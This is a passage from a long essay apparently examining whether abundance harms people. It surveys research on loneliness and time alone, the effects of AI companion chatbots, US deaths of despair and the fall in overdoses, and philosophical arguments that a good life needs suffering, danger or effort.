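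The result can also depend on where a series starts. *Two decades of loneliness among children and adolescents* reports that 15.5 per cent of young Germans were lonely in 2003–06, fewer than 10 per cent over the next two years, and 14.3 per cent in 2014–17. A series starting at the low point would show a marked rise before the pandemic, even though loneliness in 2014–17 was still slightly below its 2003–06 level. Loneliness then reached 34.6 per cent in 2020 and declined afterwards.

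Older people have mostly become less lonely or stayed the same. *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?* reports that loneliness fell from 20.1 per cent in 1998 to 15.5 per cent in 2018. Loneliness that persisted across three successive surveys also became less common. Mays, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Trends in Loneliness Across Four Decades in the Framingham Heart Study*, found that frequent loneliness had declined since the 1980s at all ages. The Framingham participants come from families recruited around one town in Massachusetts, so they do not represent the whole country. Both studies end before the pandemic.

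In the 17 European countries that Amendola and von Wyl studied, the share of people who had felt lonely at least some of the time in the past week fell from 30 to 27 per cent between 2006 and 2015. Average loneliness fell significantly in five of the countries and rose significantly in none. The OECD's later figures, for a somewhat different group of countries, show a rise mainly in mild loneliness. The share of Europeans who were never lonely fell from 59 per cent in 2018 to 51 per cent in 2022, while the share who were lonely most or all of the time barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.8 per cent. In England and Canada, loneliness had not returned to its earlier level by 2023 or 2024.

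*Increasing loneliness in Japan, 1983–2023* (Homma and Takase, 2026) combined average scores on the UCLA loneliness scale from 81 studies. Later studies tended to report higher scores, even among those from before 2019, but in that earlier group the year accounted for only about 7 per cent of the differences in average scores. Adolescents became lonelier, while adults and old people showed no significant change. When Homma and Takase account for age group and the version of the questionnaire, their table gives the year a negative coefficient, which would mean that loneliness fell, although they describe it as a rise. A long-term rise in Japan is therefore plausible for the young but not well established for the population as a whole.

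The evidence is thinner for South Korea. One-person households rose from 9 per cent of the total in 1990 to over a third now. In 2024 Seoul launched a programme against loneliness and "lonely deaths", in which people die alone and nobody finds the body for some time. The OECD cites an estimate that isolation among young adults costs the country 7 trillion won, or 21 million won per isolated person, which implies that about 330,000 young people are isolated. These figures explain why the government is worried, but they do not measure changes in how lonely South Koreans feel.

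China is an exception to the good news about older people. *The Association between Social Participation and Loneliness of the Chinese Older Adults* reports that people in their sixties were lonelier in 2018 than people of that age had been in 2013. The economy grew rapidly in that period, but five years is too short to show that growth was the cause, and many older Chinese had also seen their children move to the cities.

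### More time alone and fewer visits

Time alone has risen much more clearly than loneliness, especially in the United States. In *A twenty-first century of solitude?*, Atalay (2024) used time diaries to measure the share of waking time Americans spend alone, excluding work and personal care. That share rose from 43.5 per cent in 2003 to 48.7 per cent in 2019 and 49.7 per cent in 2022. Between 2003 and 2022, the share spent with people from other households fell from 21.9 to 14.3 per cent.

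Americans spent 5.8 waking hours a day alone in 2010, including time at work, according to Sherwood News. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics* gives 6.82 hours for 2025, up from 6.66 in 2024. The latest increase is uncertain because a government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks in autumn 2025, according to PPC Land. The longer trend is clear and is steepest among the young. Our World in Data (2025) reports that Americans aged 15 to 29 spent about four hours a day alone in 2010 and six in 2023.

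Europeans also see each other less, though many now call or write more often. The OECD's figures for 21 European countries show the share of people who do each of the following every day.

| Every day | 2006 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet friends in person | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| Meet family from other households | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Contact friends by phone or online | 24% | 26% | 28% |
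| Contact family by phone or online | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| Meet friends in person (ages 16 to 24) | 53% | 44% | 36% |

Europeans met their friends less often between 2006 and 2015, but their loneliness fell slightly. Older Americans also became less lonely while Americans of all ages spent more time alone. Someone who used to see friends every day and now sees them twice a week may still see them as often as they want.

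Being alone may still make people less happy in ways that questions about loneliness don't measure. Atalay found that the same person reports being happier during shared activities than during solitary ones, even when the activities are of the same type. People may choose to be alone when they are already tired or sad, which would explain part of the difference. Americans also spend over an hour less time alone on weekend days and holidays than on weekdays, which fits the earlier evidence that people have more company when others are free too.

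### How wealth could isolate people

Privacy is one of the first things people buy when they can afford it. A student rents a flat instead of a room in someone's house, and a widow no longer has to move in with her son. In the European Union, the number of one-adult households without children has grown by 21 per cent since 2013. The OECD reports that 14 per cent of Europeans who live alone are often lonely, compared with 3.6 per cent of those who live with others.

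Even if living alone caused that entire difference, its effect on a country's level of loneliness would be modest. If the share of people living alone rose from 20 to 25 per cent, the share who were often lonely would rise from about 5.7 to 6.2 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because many people live alone after a death or a divorce that would have made them lonely in any household. Nearly half of Finnish households have only one person, yet Finland is among the countries where Gallup found the least loneliness, at 11 per cent.

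Wealth may also weaken ties between neighbours, because people who don't need each other's help may never get to know one another. There is little direct evidence on this. Gallup's survey results suggest the opposite, since about 20 per cent of people in its worldwide sample say they have nobody to count on, compared with 9.6 per cent in OECD countries. But people who rarely need help may overestimate how much they can count on their friends. The OECD share has also risen slightly, from 8.9 per cent in 2017–19.

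Research on families suggests that public services change the kind of help relatives give but do not end it. Brandt, Haberkern and Szydlik (2009), in *Intergenerational Help and Care in Europe*, found that where services for old people are better, adult children are more likely to help their parents with things like housework and less likely to provide regular nursing care. A daughter who does not have to wash her father every morning may have more energy to take him out. It is unclear whether the same is true of neighbours, who have no family tie to keep them in touch.

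The evidence is better for home entertainment. Atalay found that all groups of Americans spend more of their time on leisure at home, mostly watching television and, to a lesser extent, playing video games. Total time at home, apart from sleep and personal care, rose from 7.7 hours a day in 2003 to 9.1 in 2024. Axios (2026) reports that the time Americans spend socialising fell over two decades from 45 minutes a day to 35, and from an hour to 35 minutes among those aged 15 to 24. Television and games are a small example of the abundance that utopians expect, since they are already so cheap that nearly everyone can have as much of them as they like, and people have responded partly by staying in.

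Smaller families also leave people with less company. Americans whose youngest child is under six spend 4.3 waking hours a day alone, while those with no children at home spend 7.7. In Japan, loneliness scores rose over forty years as households shrank and national output grew, but steady trends over the same period will be correlated whether or not one caused the other. Atalay finds that smaller households and an older population explain part of the American increase in time alone, but that time alone also rose substantially among people of the same age and household size.

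Some of the rival explanations fit the evidence better than wealth does. Atalay found that between 2003 and 2019, the share of non-work time Americans spent alone rose by 7.0 percentage points in low-income households and by 3.4 in high-income ones. If wealth itself isolated people, the richest should have seen the biggest increase. High earners do spend more hours alone in total, at 7.7 a day for the top quarter of full-time employees and 6.1 for the bottom quarter, but those figures include work, and well-paid people more often work from home.

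Ageing increases time alone without necessarily making people lonely. Americans aged 75 and over spend 8.3 hours a day alone, three hours more than teenagers, but teenagers report the most loneliness in WHO's figures. Ill health seems to matter more than age. In the European data, people with a disability were far lonelier than others and did not share in the decline in loneliness up to 2015. Illness keeps people at home, but loneliness can also damage health, which may explain part of the link.

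Phones are the usual explanation for the change among the young, and the timing fits, since loneliness at school began to rise around 2012. But young Europeans do not seem to have simply moved their friendships online. The share of 16- to 24-year-olds who contacted friends remotely every day was about 64 per cent in both 2015 and 2022, while the share who met friends daily kept falling. Phones may still have caused the decline in meetings if young people now spend that time watching videos alone.

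### Company from a machine

Chatbots offer lonely people company at almost no cost. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to an AI companion as after talking to another person, and more than after watching videos. In another experiment, people who used an AI companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each conversation.

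The benefit is harder to find over longer periods. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)* compared people who chatted daily with Replika, a popular companion app, to people who played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)*, a review that summarises the trial, reports that after three weeks the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

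*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers varied whether the chatbot spoke or wrote and what people talked to it about. Loneliness fell very slightly on average, and so did the time participants spent with other people. But everyone used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes. Participants who used the chatbot most became more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, and people who were already struggling may have used it more.

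Defining loneliness as the gap between the company people have and the company they want creates a further difficulty. A chatbot could close that gap by leading its users to want less human company, and they would then report less loneliness while seeing even less of their friends. That might be good for someone who is housebound and has outlived everyone they knew. But a shy fifteen-year-old could give up friendships before finding out what they are like, and this would count as an improvement in a loneliness survey.

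## Deaths of despair in rich countries

In 2015 the Princeton economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that middle-aged white Americans were dying at a rising rate, although their country was one of the richest in the world and growing richer. Most of the rise came from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease, which they later called "deaths of despair". These deaths may support doubts that abundance is good for people, depending on who died and why.

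### The rise in deaths among less-educated Americans

From 1978 to 1998, the death rate of white non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 fell by about 2 per cent a year, in line with other rich countries. Case and Deaton (2015), in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans*, found that it then rose by half a per cent a year until 2013, while rates in other rich countries kept falling. If the earlier decline had continued, about 490,000 fewer people would have died from 1999 to 2013.

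Part of the rise came from aging within the group. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that as the baby boomers aged, the average age of people between 45 and 54 rose slightly, and older people are more likely to die. Once he adjusted for this, the death rate rose until about 2005 and then stayed roughly level. That trend is less dramatic but still bad, because death rates for people of the same age in France and Sweden were falling every year.

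The trend depended heavily on education. Between 1999 and 2013, the yearly death rate rose by 134 per 100,000, to 736, among middle-aged white people who had gone no further than high school. It hardly changed among those with some college education and fell by 57, to 178, among those with a four-year degree. In the least educated group, deaths from drug and alcohol poisoning more than quadrupled. Middle-aged white people as a whole also reported more pain and worse mental health, and the share who said they were unable to work doubled to 9 per cent.

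*Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults* (Case and Deaton, 2023) extended the comparison to Americans of all races aged 25 to 84. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age.

| Cause of death | No degree, 1992 | No degree, 2019 | Degree, 1992 | Degree, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6 | 45 | 2 | 7 |
| Suicide | 16 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Alcohol | 21 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
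| All three | 43 | 95 | 26 | 29 |

Deaths of despair are still uncommon. At the 2019 rate for people without a degree, a person would have a nearly 4 in 100 chance of dying this way between the ages of 25 and 65, compared with less than 2 in 100 at the 1992 rate.

In 1992, a 25-year-old American with a degree could expect to live 2.6 years longer than one without. The gap grew to 6.3 years by 2019 and, during the pandemic, to 8.5 years in 2021. Before the pandemic, Americans with degrees lived almost as long as the Japanese. Deaths of despair account for only about a fifth of the growth in the mortality gap between 1992 and 2019. Cancer and cardiovascular disease together account for a third, because deaths from both fell faster among people with degrees. Less-educated Americans therefore fell behind partly because they benefited less from better medicine and the decline of smoking, and that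 may have little to do with despair.

### How Case and Deaton explain the deaths

In *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), Case and Deaton blame these deaths on a long deterioration in working-class life. They had already outlined this explanation in *Deaths of despair redux* (2018), where they insist that "deaths of despair" is "a label, not an explanation". They trace the deterioration to Americans without a degree who became adults after 1970. These Americans found fewer good jobs than their parents had, and more of them left the labour force. They married less, and more of the fathers lived apart from children they barely knew. Unions, which had given workers a say at work and in local politics, declined, and religious practice changed.

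These losses overlap with the latent benefits of work that Jahoda described, such as status and contact with others. Pay also matters. The typical worker with a degree earned 41 per cent more than one without in 1979 and 80 per cent more in 2019.

Case and Deaton attribute the deaths to harm that builds up over decades, not to recent falls in income. The deaths rose steadily through the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, and their pattern across age and ethnic groups did not match changes in those groups' incomes.

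That makes the explanation hard to test. Marriage, unions and factory jobs declined over the same decades, as did many other things. A national trend cannot show which of these declines mattered, or why the deaths began to rise in the late 1990s rather than the 1980s, when many of the factories closed.

### How much the drug supply explains

The economist Christopher Ruhm thinks drugs explain the timing of these deaths. Doctors began prescribing far more opioid painkillers in the late 1990s. When the authorities tightened the rules, many users moved to heroin, which was becoming cheaper and purer, and later to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin.

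*Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic* (Ruhm, 2019) compared American counties between 1999 and 2015. Drug deaths rose more in counties whose economies were doing badly, but local economic decline explained less than a tenth of the overall rise, and possibly none of it. An earlier version of the study, *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?*, concludes that improving the economies of struggling places would probably not prevent many drug deaths.

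Case and Deaton replied that they had never blamed economic changes after 1999. A county that lost its steel mill in 1982 might have had a stable economy since, so in Ruhm's comparison, overdoses there would count against an economic explanation, even though the closure could be the kind of loss Case and Deaton mean. They accept that drugs made things much worse, but point out that suicide among white people of working age rose in every state between 1999 and 2015.

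Despair and drug supply can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people use illegal opioids in a town with few good jobs, and 2 in every 1,000 do in a prosperous town. If 1 per cent of users die each year, the poor town has 10 deaths per 100,000 people and the prosperous one has 2. If fentanyl raises users' risk to 5 per cent, those rates rise to 50 and 10. The change in the drug causes the whole increase, since the number of users stays the same, but most of the extra deaths are in the poor town because more people there were already using opioids.

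In this example, drug deaths rise fivefold in both towns. In Case and Deaton's figures, they rose about sevenfold among people without a degree and three- to fourfold among those with one. So a deadlier supply that affected all users equally cannot be the whole explanation. Either drugs reached people without a degree more easily, for example because they did more physical work and doctors prescribed them more painkillers, or their lives got worse in ways that led more of them to use drugs, or both.

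Direct measures of despair give only limited support to Case and Deaton. The Institute for Family Studies' *Are deaths of despair really caused by despair* reports that a later paper by Ruhm found that worsening mental health had a real but small effect on these deaths.

### The fall in overdose deaths after 2023

Deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide all fell significantly in 2024, for the first time since at least 1999, according to Trust for America's Health's *Combined Deaths from Alcohol, Drugs and Suicide Declined by 16% in 2024* (2026). But the declines were very unequal. The rates below are per 100,000 people and come from the organisation's full report, *Pain in the Nation 2026*.

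| Cause of death | Rate in 2023 | Rate in 2024 | Deaths in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 31.3 | 23.1 | 79,384 |
| Suicide | 14.1 | 13.7 | 48,824 |
| Alcohol | 12.6 | 12.1 | 46,714 |

Overdoses account for about 90% of the total decline. The alcohol figures cover liver disease, alcohol poisoning and other conditions that drinking causes, but not drunken accidents.

US overdose deaths have kept falling. *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2026) gives a provisional estimate of 69,973 for 2025, almost 14 per cent below the comparable estimate for 2024. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, puts the figure for the year to April 2026 at 66,937, about 40 per cent below the peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality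 in the United States*, report 48,789 suicides in 2025, almost exactly as many as in 2024, and the country's lowest overall death rate on record.

Deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol had already begun to move separately. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) reports that the suicide rate rose from 2003 to 2018 but was no higher in 2023 than in 2018. Overdose deaths, meanwhile, rose sharply and then began to fall. In 2020, when the pandemic left many people isolated and out of work, deaths from drugs and alcohol rose while suicides fell. If the same despair drove all three, they should have moved more closely together, as they did before 2013.

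Jobs, marriages and communities also did not recover enough after 2023 to explain a 40 per cent fall in overdose deaths. Less-educated workers' pay had improved after the pandemic, but overdose deaths peaked around the same time. Changes in the drugs themselves explain the fall better. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026), by Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, reports fentanyl concentrations in urine tests from patients in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, concentrations fell by about a third in the Midwest, somewhat more in the Northeast and almost two-thirds in the South. In the West they fell at first, then more than tripled after the third quarter of 2024, as powder replaced weaker counterfeit pills. Overdose deaths began to rise in several western states at about the same time.

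This is good evidence that the strength of the drugs affects how many people die, though people in treatment may not be typical users. Dasgupta warns against looking for a single cause. Users may have changed their habits, and more people now carry naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Some of the people at highest risk have already died.

The combined death rate from all three causes was 47.7 per 100,000 in 2024, down from a peak of 59.6 in 2021 but still above the pre-pandemic rates of 44.6 in 2019 and 34.6 in 2014 (Panchal, 2026, *3 Things to Know About Substance Use and Suicide Mortality*).

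### Changes in who has a degree

More Americans get degrees now than in 1992, so those without one may be a less healthy group than they used to be. Suppose that of every 100 people, 20 have a degree and a death rate of 300 per 100,000. Of the other 80, the healthiest ten have a rate of 400 and the rest have a rate of 800, which gives an average of 750. If universities expand and those ten get degrees, the average death rate rises from 750 to 800 among people without a degree and from 300 to 333 among those with one, even though nobody's health has changed.

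Paul Novosad, Charlie Rafkin and Sam Asher avoided this problem in *Mortality Change among Less Educated Americans* (2022) by following fixed shares of the population. They found that almost all of the rise in deaths among middle-aged white Americans between 1992 and 2018 occurred in the least educated tenth. If so, Case and Deaton are right that the rise was concentrated among the less educated, but they exaggerate how many people it affected when they describe it as a problem of the two-thirds of adults without a degree.

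Changes in the makeup of education groups cannot explain everything, however. The original finding concerned all middle-aged white Americans, and moving people between education groups does not change the total number who die. The share of that age group at each level of education was also stable from 1999 to 2013. In their 2023 paper, Case and Deaton add that each generation had a wider mortality gap than the one before, whether or not the share with degrees had grown.

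### Native Americans and Black Americans

White Americans attracted attention because their death rate had stopped falling, even though the rate for Black Americans was higher. In 2013, 582 of every 100,000 Black Americans aged 45 to 54 died, compared with 415 of every 100,000 white Americans the same age. The Black rate had fallen by more than a quarter since 1999.

Native Americans die from drugs, alcohol and suicide, which Case and Deaton call deaths of despair, far more often than anyone else. Panchal reports that their combined death rate from these causes was 130.1 per 100,000 in 2024, against 53.7 for white people. The true figure is probably higher, because death certificates often record Native Americans as belonging to another race. The National Center for Health Statistics reports in *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) that these errors lower their recorded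 death rates by about 34 per cent.

From 2018 to 2024, the combined rate rose by 43 per cent among Black Americans, 30 per cent among Hispanic Americans and only 2 per cent among white Americans. In Salon's *The "mortality gap" is growing* (2021), Deaton said that when fentanyl spread after 2010, more Black Americans without degrees began to die young. The timing again supports the drug explanation, while the concentration among people without degrees fits Case and Deaton's explanation.

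A theory about white workers losing the secure factory jobs their fathers had cannot easily explain deaths of despair among Native and Black Americans, many of whose families never had such security. A broader theory, that people suffer when an economy has little use for them, fits better. But Native Americans have also endured the loss of their land and generations of poor healthcare, so their death rate does not isolate the harm caused by a lack of good jobs.

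### Other rich countries

Most rich countries also had robots, Chinese imports and closed factories, but did not have America's rise in deaths. Case and Deaton noted in 2015 that typical earnings had grown even more slowly in some of them than in the United States. In *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century* (2017), they found that death rates were falling among middle-aged people at every level of education in most of the rich world.

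Deaths of despair rose in England, but less than in the United States, according to *They're Lacking Purpose. It's a Recipe for Suicide*. *An ecological study of temporal trends in 'deaths of despair'* reports that British suicides had been increasing since 2016 and that drug deaths were also rising. In Italy, deaths of despair became less common, according to *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy*.

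Suicide rates have fallen in some rich countries and risen in others. In Finland and Denmark the rate has fallen by more than half since about 1990. In Japan the number of suicides jumped by about a third in 1998, after a banking crisis, and stayed above 30,000 a year until 2011. By 2019 it had fallen to about 20,000. South Korea's rate roughly tripled between the mid-1990s and 2011 and is still the highest in the OECD.

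If wealth itself drove people to suicide, growth should have raised the rate in all these countries. South Korea, which became rich very quickly, seems to support that idea most, but its rate has been highest among old people, about four in ten of whom are poor by the country's standards. They had expected their children to support them, and the economy changed faster than the government could build a pension system, so they got little of the country's new wealth.

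Comparisons between rich and poor countries give the theory slightly more support. Oishi and Diener found more suicide in richer countries and linked this to people there finding less meaning in life. However, many poor countries record suicides badly, especially where suicide is a crime or a disgrace.

Case and Deaton point out that European countries built welfare states that help people who lose their jobs to trade or automation, which may be why similar technology did less damage there. But European doctors also prescribed far fewer strong opioids, and this alone could explain much of the difference. The distinction matters for an automated future because a generous income would provide the support of a welfare state but would not limit opioid prescriptions.

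### Growing richer while some people lose ground

Deaths of despair are concentrated among people whose pay and prospects had fallen behind. Anne Case said in an interview about the 2023 paper, "GDP may be doing great, but people are dying in increasing numbers". Americans with degrees, who gained most from economic growth, had almost no increase in these deaths before the pandemic, and their suicide rate fell slightly. To show that abundance is dangerous, a critic would need to find these deaths among people who had everything they wanted.

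The critic could answer that almost all these people were rich by the standards of 1930. Most had a car, heating and enough to eat, and Keynes might have said that they had met their absolute needs. This is a fair objection to the view that cheap goods are enough. But many were in chronic pain or unable to work, and they lived in a country where losing a job can mean losing health insurance, so they lacked the security that the utopian case promises.

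The low death rate among Americans with degrees does not prove the utopians right either. These graduates have money, but most also have jobs in which other people need them, so it is unclear whether money alone would protect them. Death certificates record education but not wealth, so these studies cannot identify people who were rich and had no need to work.

The American record is more useful as a warning about the transition. National income grew for decades while many people's position got worse. If Case and Deaton are right, the harm also appeared late, since people who entered a worse labour market in the 1970s began dying in larger numbers in the late 1990s. A government that looked only at death rates in the first ten years of mass automation could conclude too early that people were coping. Most Americans without a degree also still had jobs, whereas full automation would leave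 people with much less to offer an employer.

The drug explanation should also worry utopians. Fentanyl has killed so many people partly because it is strong and laboratories can make it cheaply, without poppy fields or many workers. Machines that make nearly everything cheap could make other harmful products cheap too, and people who had just lost their jobs would be among those with the most time to use them.

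The fall in deaths since 2023 is more encouraging, because it happened without a return of the old factory jobs. A society can apparently prevent many of these deaths even if it cannot reverse the economic changes behind some of them. But mortality figures don't measure whether survivors' lives improve, and a man revived with naloxone may go home to the same pain and still have little to fill his week.

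## Whether a good life needs hardship or effort

Deaths of despair are concentrated among people whose circumstances had worsened, but several philosophers and writers have argued that people with everything they needed would be worse off too. They thought struggle makes life enjoyable or worthwhile, and that people would miss it however fairly a society shared its wealth.

The argument has four premises:

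1. Abundance would remove struggle from people's lives.
2. Part of what makes a life good, such as pleasure, character or meaning, depends on struggle.
3. People could not make up for the loss with struggles they chose for themselves.
4. The loss would outweigh the benefits of ending poverty and drudgery.

Defenders of the argument say the most about the second premise and very little about the fourth. They also use "struggle" to mean at least four things: suffering, danger, effort and being needed by others. These often occur separately. A patient with toothache suffers without achieving anything, and a pianist can work hard in safety. A grandmother can be needed with little effort on her part, as when a baby sleeps on her lap all afternoon.

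### Suffering

In an essay of 1851, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer predicted that people in a land of milk and honey, where every wish came true at once, would end up suffering more than nature makes them suffer now. They would die of boredom, hang themselves or start killing one another (*The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*).

Schopenhauer thought that pain is real, while pleasure is only the end of a pain or the satisfaction of a desire, so people who get what they want have nothing left to enjoy. In a passage reprinted as *Schopenhauer On Boredom's Harsh Message*, he adds that if life had any value in itself, merely existing would satisfy us and nobody would ever be bored. He therefore expected the poor to spend their lives fighting need, and the rich to wage what he elsewhere called a "constant and often desperate battle with boredom".

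Schopenhauer's theory that pleasure is only the relief of a want is too sweeping. Plato pointed out that people can enjoy a pleasant smell without first having missed it, and the same is true of a good joke or an unexpected letter. Many wants also return by themselves, so a person who eats lunch will be hungry again by evening. Schopenhauer's imaginary country also offers more than machines could, because everyone there wins the person they love without difficulty, while people in an automated society could still be rejected.

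Schopenhauer allowed one exception. He thought people could also enjoy purely intellectual activity, in which they look at life from outside, like an audience at a play. A contented monk might live this way, with simple food, a warm cell and good health, spending his days in prayer and reading. He would suffer very little, and it would be strange to say that his life lacked something because he had not suffered more. Few people may have the temperament to live like him, but his example shows that a good life does not require much suffering.

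John Stuart Mill once shared Schopenhauer's fear. He recalls in his *Autobiography* that in the autumn of 1826, as a young campaigner for social reform, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every change he wanted happened instantly. He realised that he would not, and he was depressed for months. He also began to worry that if reformers made everyone free and comfortable, the pleasures of life would no longer be kept fresh by "struggle and privation" and might stop being pleasures.

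Mill's crisis is weak evidence that a good life needs hardship or effort, because he was already in what he called "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself whether achieving all his aims would make him happy. Hardly anything gave him pleasure that winter, including music, so he might have answered no whatever he had imagined. He also changed his mind later, which anyone citing his crisis against utopia should mention. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems and found in them a happiness that had no connection with struggle and that every improvement in society would make richer. He decided there was lasting happiness in "tranquil contemplation".

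Schopenhauer also made a more modest claim, that everyone needs a certain amount of care, pain or trouble, as a ship needs ballast. Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver found some support for this in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), a survey of 2,398 Americans. People who had lived through some serious adversity, such as an illness or a death in the family, reported less distress and more life satisfaction than people who had lived through a great deal of it or none.

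However, people who report no adversity are unusual, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. If some adversity does make people tougher, that toughness is useful mainly because they will face more adversity later. Abundance would not end adversity in any case, since parents would still die and marriages would still break up.

### Danger

In the 1890s the psychologist and philosopher William James went to Chautauqua, a summer community on a lake in New York State, for a day. He was enchanted and stayed a week. The community offered lectures, sport, a choir of seven hundred and endless ice-cream soda, and had no poverty, crime or police. But when he left, James writes in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (1899), he caught himself saying, "Ouf! what a relief!" He decided the place lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant strength, intensity and danger.

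George Orwell argued in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) that every machine tends to become safer and easier to use, and that physical courage could hardly survive in a world without physical danger. He thought H. G. Wells's utopian novels were inconsistent because their characters lived in perfect safety and yet were brave. Such people would have to create artificial dangers to keep their courage in practice, which he found as absurd as a stockbroker going to the office in chain mail.

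Even if Orwell is right that courage would become rarer, people would not necessarily be worse off. Towns need brave firefighters because houses burn down. People would make every house fireproof if they could, and nobody would start fires to keep firefighters brave. Courage is valuable mainly because it helps protect people from harm. It may also be admirable for its own sake, but people who would otherwise die in fires could reasonably doubt that this justifies keeping the danger.

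Mountaineers are a harder case, because they seek danger even though they have plenty of safe ways to spend a weekend. But they usually carry a rope, check the forecast and turn back if the snow looks unstable. Given a choice between a very difficult climb above a perfect safety net and an easy walk on which falling rocks kill one walker in a hundred at random, few climbers would choose the walk. Danger seems to add something for them only when their own skill keeps them alive, because every move then matters. Some want that enough to climb without a rope, and people in an abundant society could do the same.

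James also moved beyond his longing for danger. On the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman on the edge of a tall iron structure and felt he had missed the heroism of ordinary labour all around him. For a while he agreed with Tolstoy that the labouring poor live the deepest lives. Then he considered Walter Wyckoff's experience as an unskilled labourer demolishing buildings at West Point. Wyckoff wrote that he and his fellow workers felt no pride in the work, longed for the signal to stop, and led "hard, barren, hopeless lives".

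James concluded that a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it. By an ideal he meant a consciously held aim that is new to the person who holds it. This combination is missing in a dreamer who never acts and in a labourer who endures a day's work just for a meal and a bed. Wyckoff had both the ideal and the endurance, because he laboured in order to understand other people's lives. James thought people could achieve this combination under any conditions, and that redistributing wealth would make no great difference to it. He supposed that the people at Chautauqua also had inner struggles, which he had been unable to see. His considered view is that comfort and meaning are compatible, provided that people keep working at something difficult, although critics of comfort can still draw on his first reaction to Chautauqua.

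### Effort

Orwell too thought that the need for effort mattered more than the loss of courage. He wrote that "life has got to be lived largely in terms of effort", because eating, talking, playing games and lounging about cannot fill a lifetime. He imagined six men whom a machine has freed from digging a trench. They might like to take up carpentry, but another machine does that better, and the same is true of cooking, mending motorbikes and everything else they turn to.

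Orwell had two objections to the idea that people whose work was automated could do carpentry as a hobby. First, modern tools and ready-made parts leave so little to do that making a table becomes duller than peeling a potato. Second, people feel obliged to use a machine if there is one, so nobody fetches water from a well when they can turn on a tap. Orwell lived forty miles from London and could have walked there with a mule, but he would have found the journey unbearable with a bus passing every ten minutes.

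Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely unintentionally tested his first objection in *The IKEA Effect* (2012). They asked some people to assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. Those who had assembled it offered 63 per cent more to keep it. A flat-pack box requires about as little skill as Orwell's table, so people can evidently get some satisfaction from very modest work. But in a further experiment, people who had to stop before they finished did not value the result more highly. Offering an extra thirty cents for a box also doesn't show that such work makes life worthwhile.

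More than a million people finish a marathon every year, though they could cover the distance with far less effort. People apparently like being busy but want a reason for it, and even a trivial reason can be enough. In *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (2010), Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang gave 98 students 15 minutes to fill. The students could hand in a form nearby and wait, or walk to a collection point farther away, and they got a sweet at either place. About a third walked when both places offered the same sweet, and nearly six in ten did when the sweets were different. Those who walked felt happier afterwards.

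Psychologists call the wider pattern the effort paradox. *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders) describes evidence from behaviour, self-reports and bodily measurements that people and other animals avoid effort when they can. Yet *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews research in which people valued things more when they had worked for them, and sometimes chose an activity, such as climbing a mountain or running an ultramarathon, because it was hard.

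Effort also seems to add meaning. Aidan Campbell, a psychology student at the University of Toronto, told the Rotman School of Management that people who have to work harder at a task find it more meaningful, although they dislike tasks at which they are bound to fail. He was discussing *Meaningfulness of Effort*, his study with Joanne Chung and Michael Inzlicht of 3,323 people, which found that some consistently draw more meaning from effort than others. *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* bears more directly on abundance. In it, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) asked whether demanding leisure could make up for shorter working hours, and concluded from five studies of 2,569 people that such leisure does provide meaning.

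Some people who seem to welcome hard tasks may just find them less hard than others do. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports experiments in which people repeatedly chose between an easy and a difficult task. They strongly preferred the easy one. A minority sometimes chose the difficult one, more often when it might earn them a larger reward, and how much the difficult task slowed people down helped to predict who chose it.

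It also matters why people value effort. They may tell themselves that anything so tiring must have been worth it, which would be a poor reason to make others do the same. Or they may learn to like effort because it has usually been rewarded. In *Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor* (2022), Georgia Clay and colleagues paid some people according to how hard they tried on a mental task. Those people later chose harder arithmetic problems, even when they were no longer paid. If people learn to like effort this way, children who can have everything without trying may never learn it unless parents and teachers deliberately reward them for trying.

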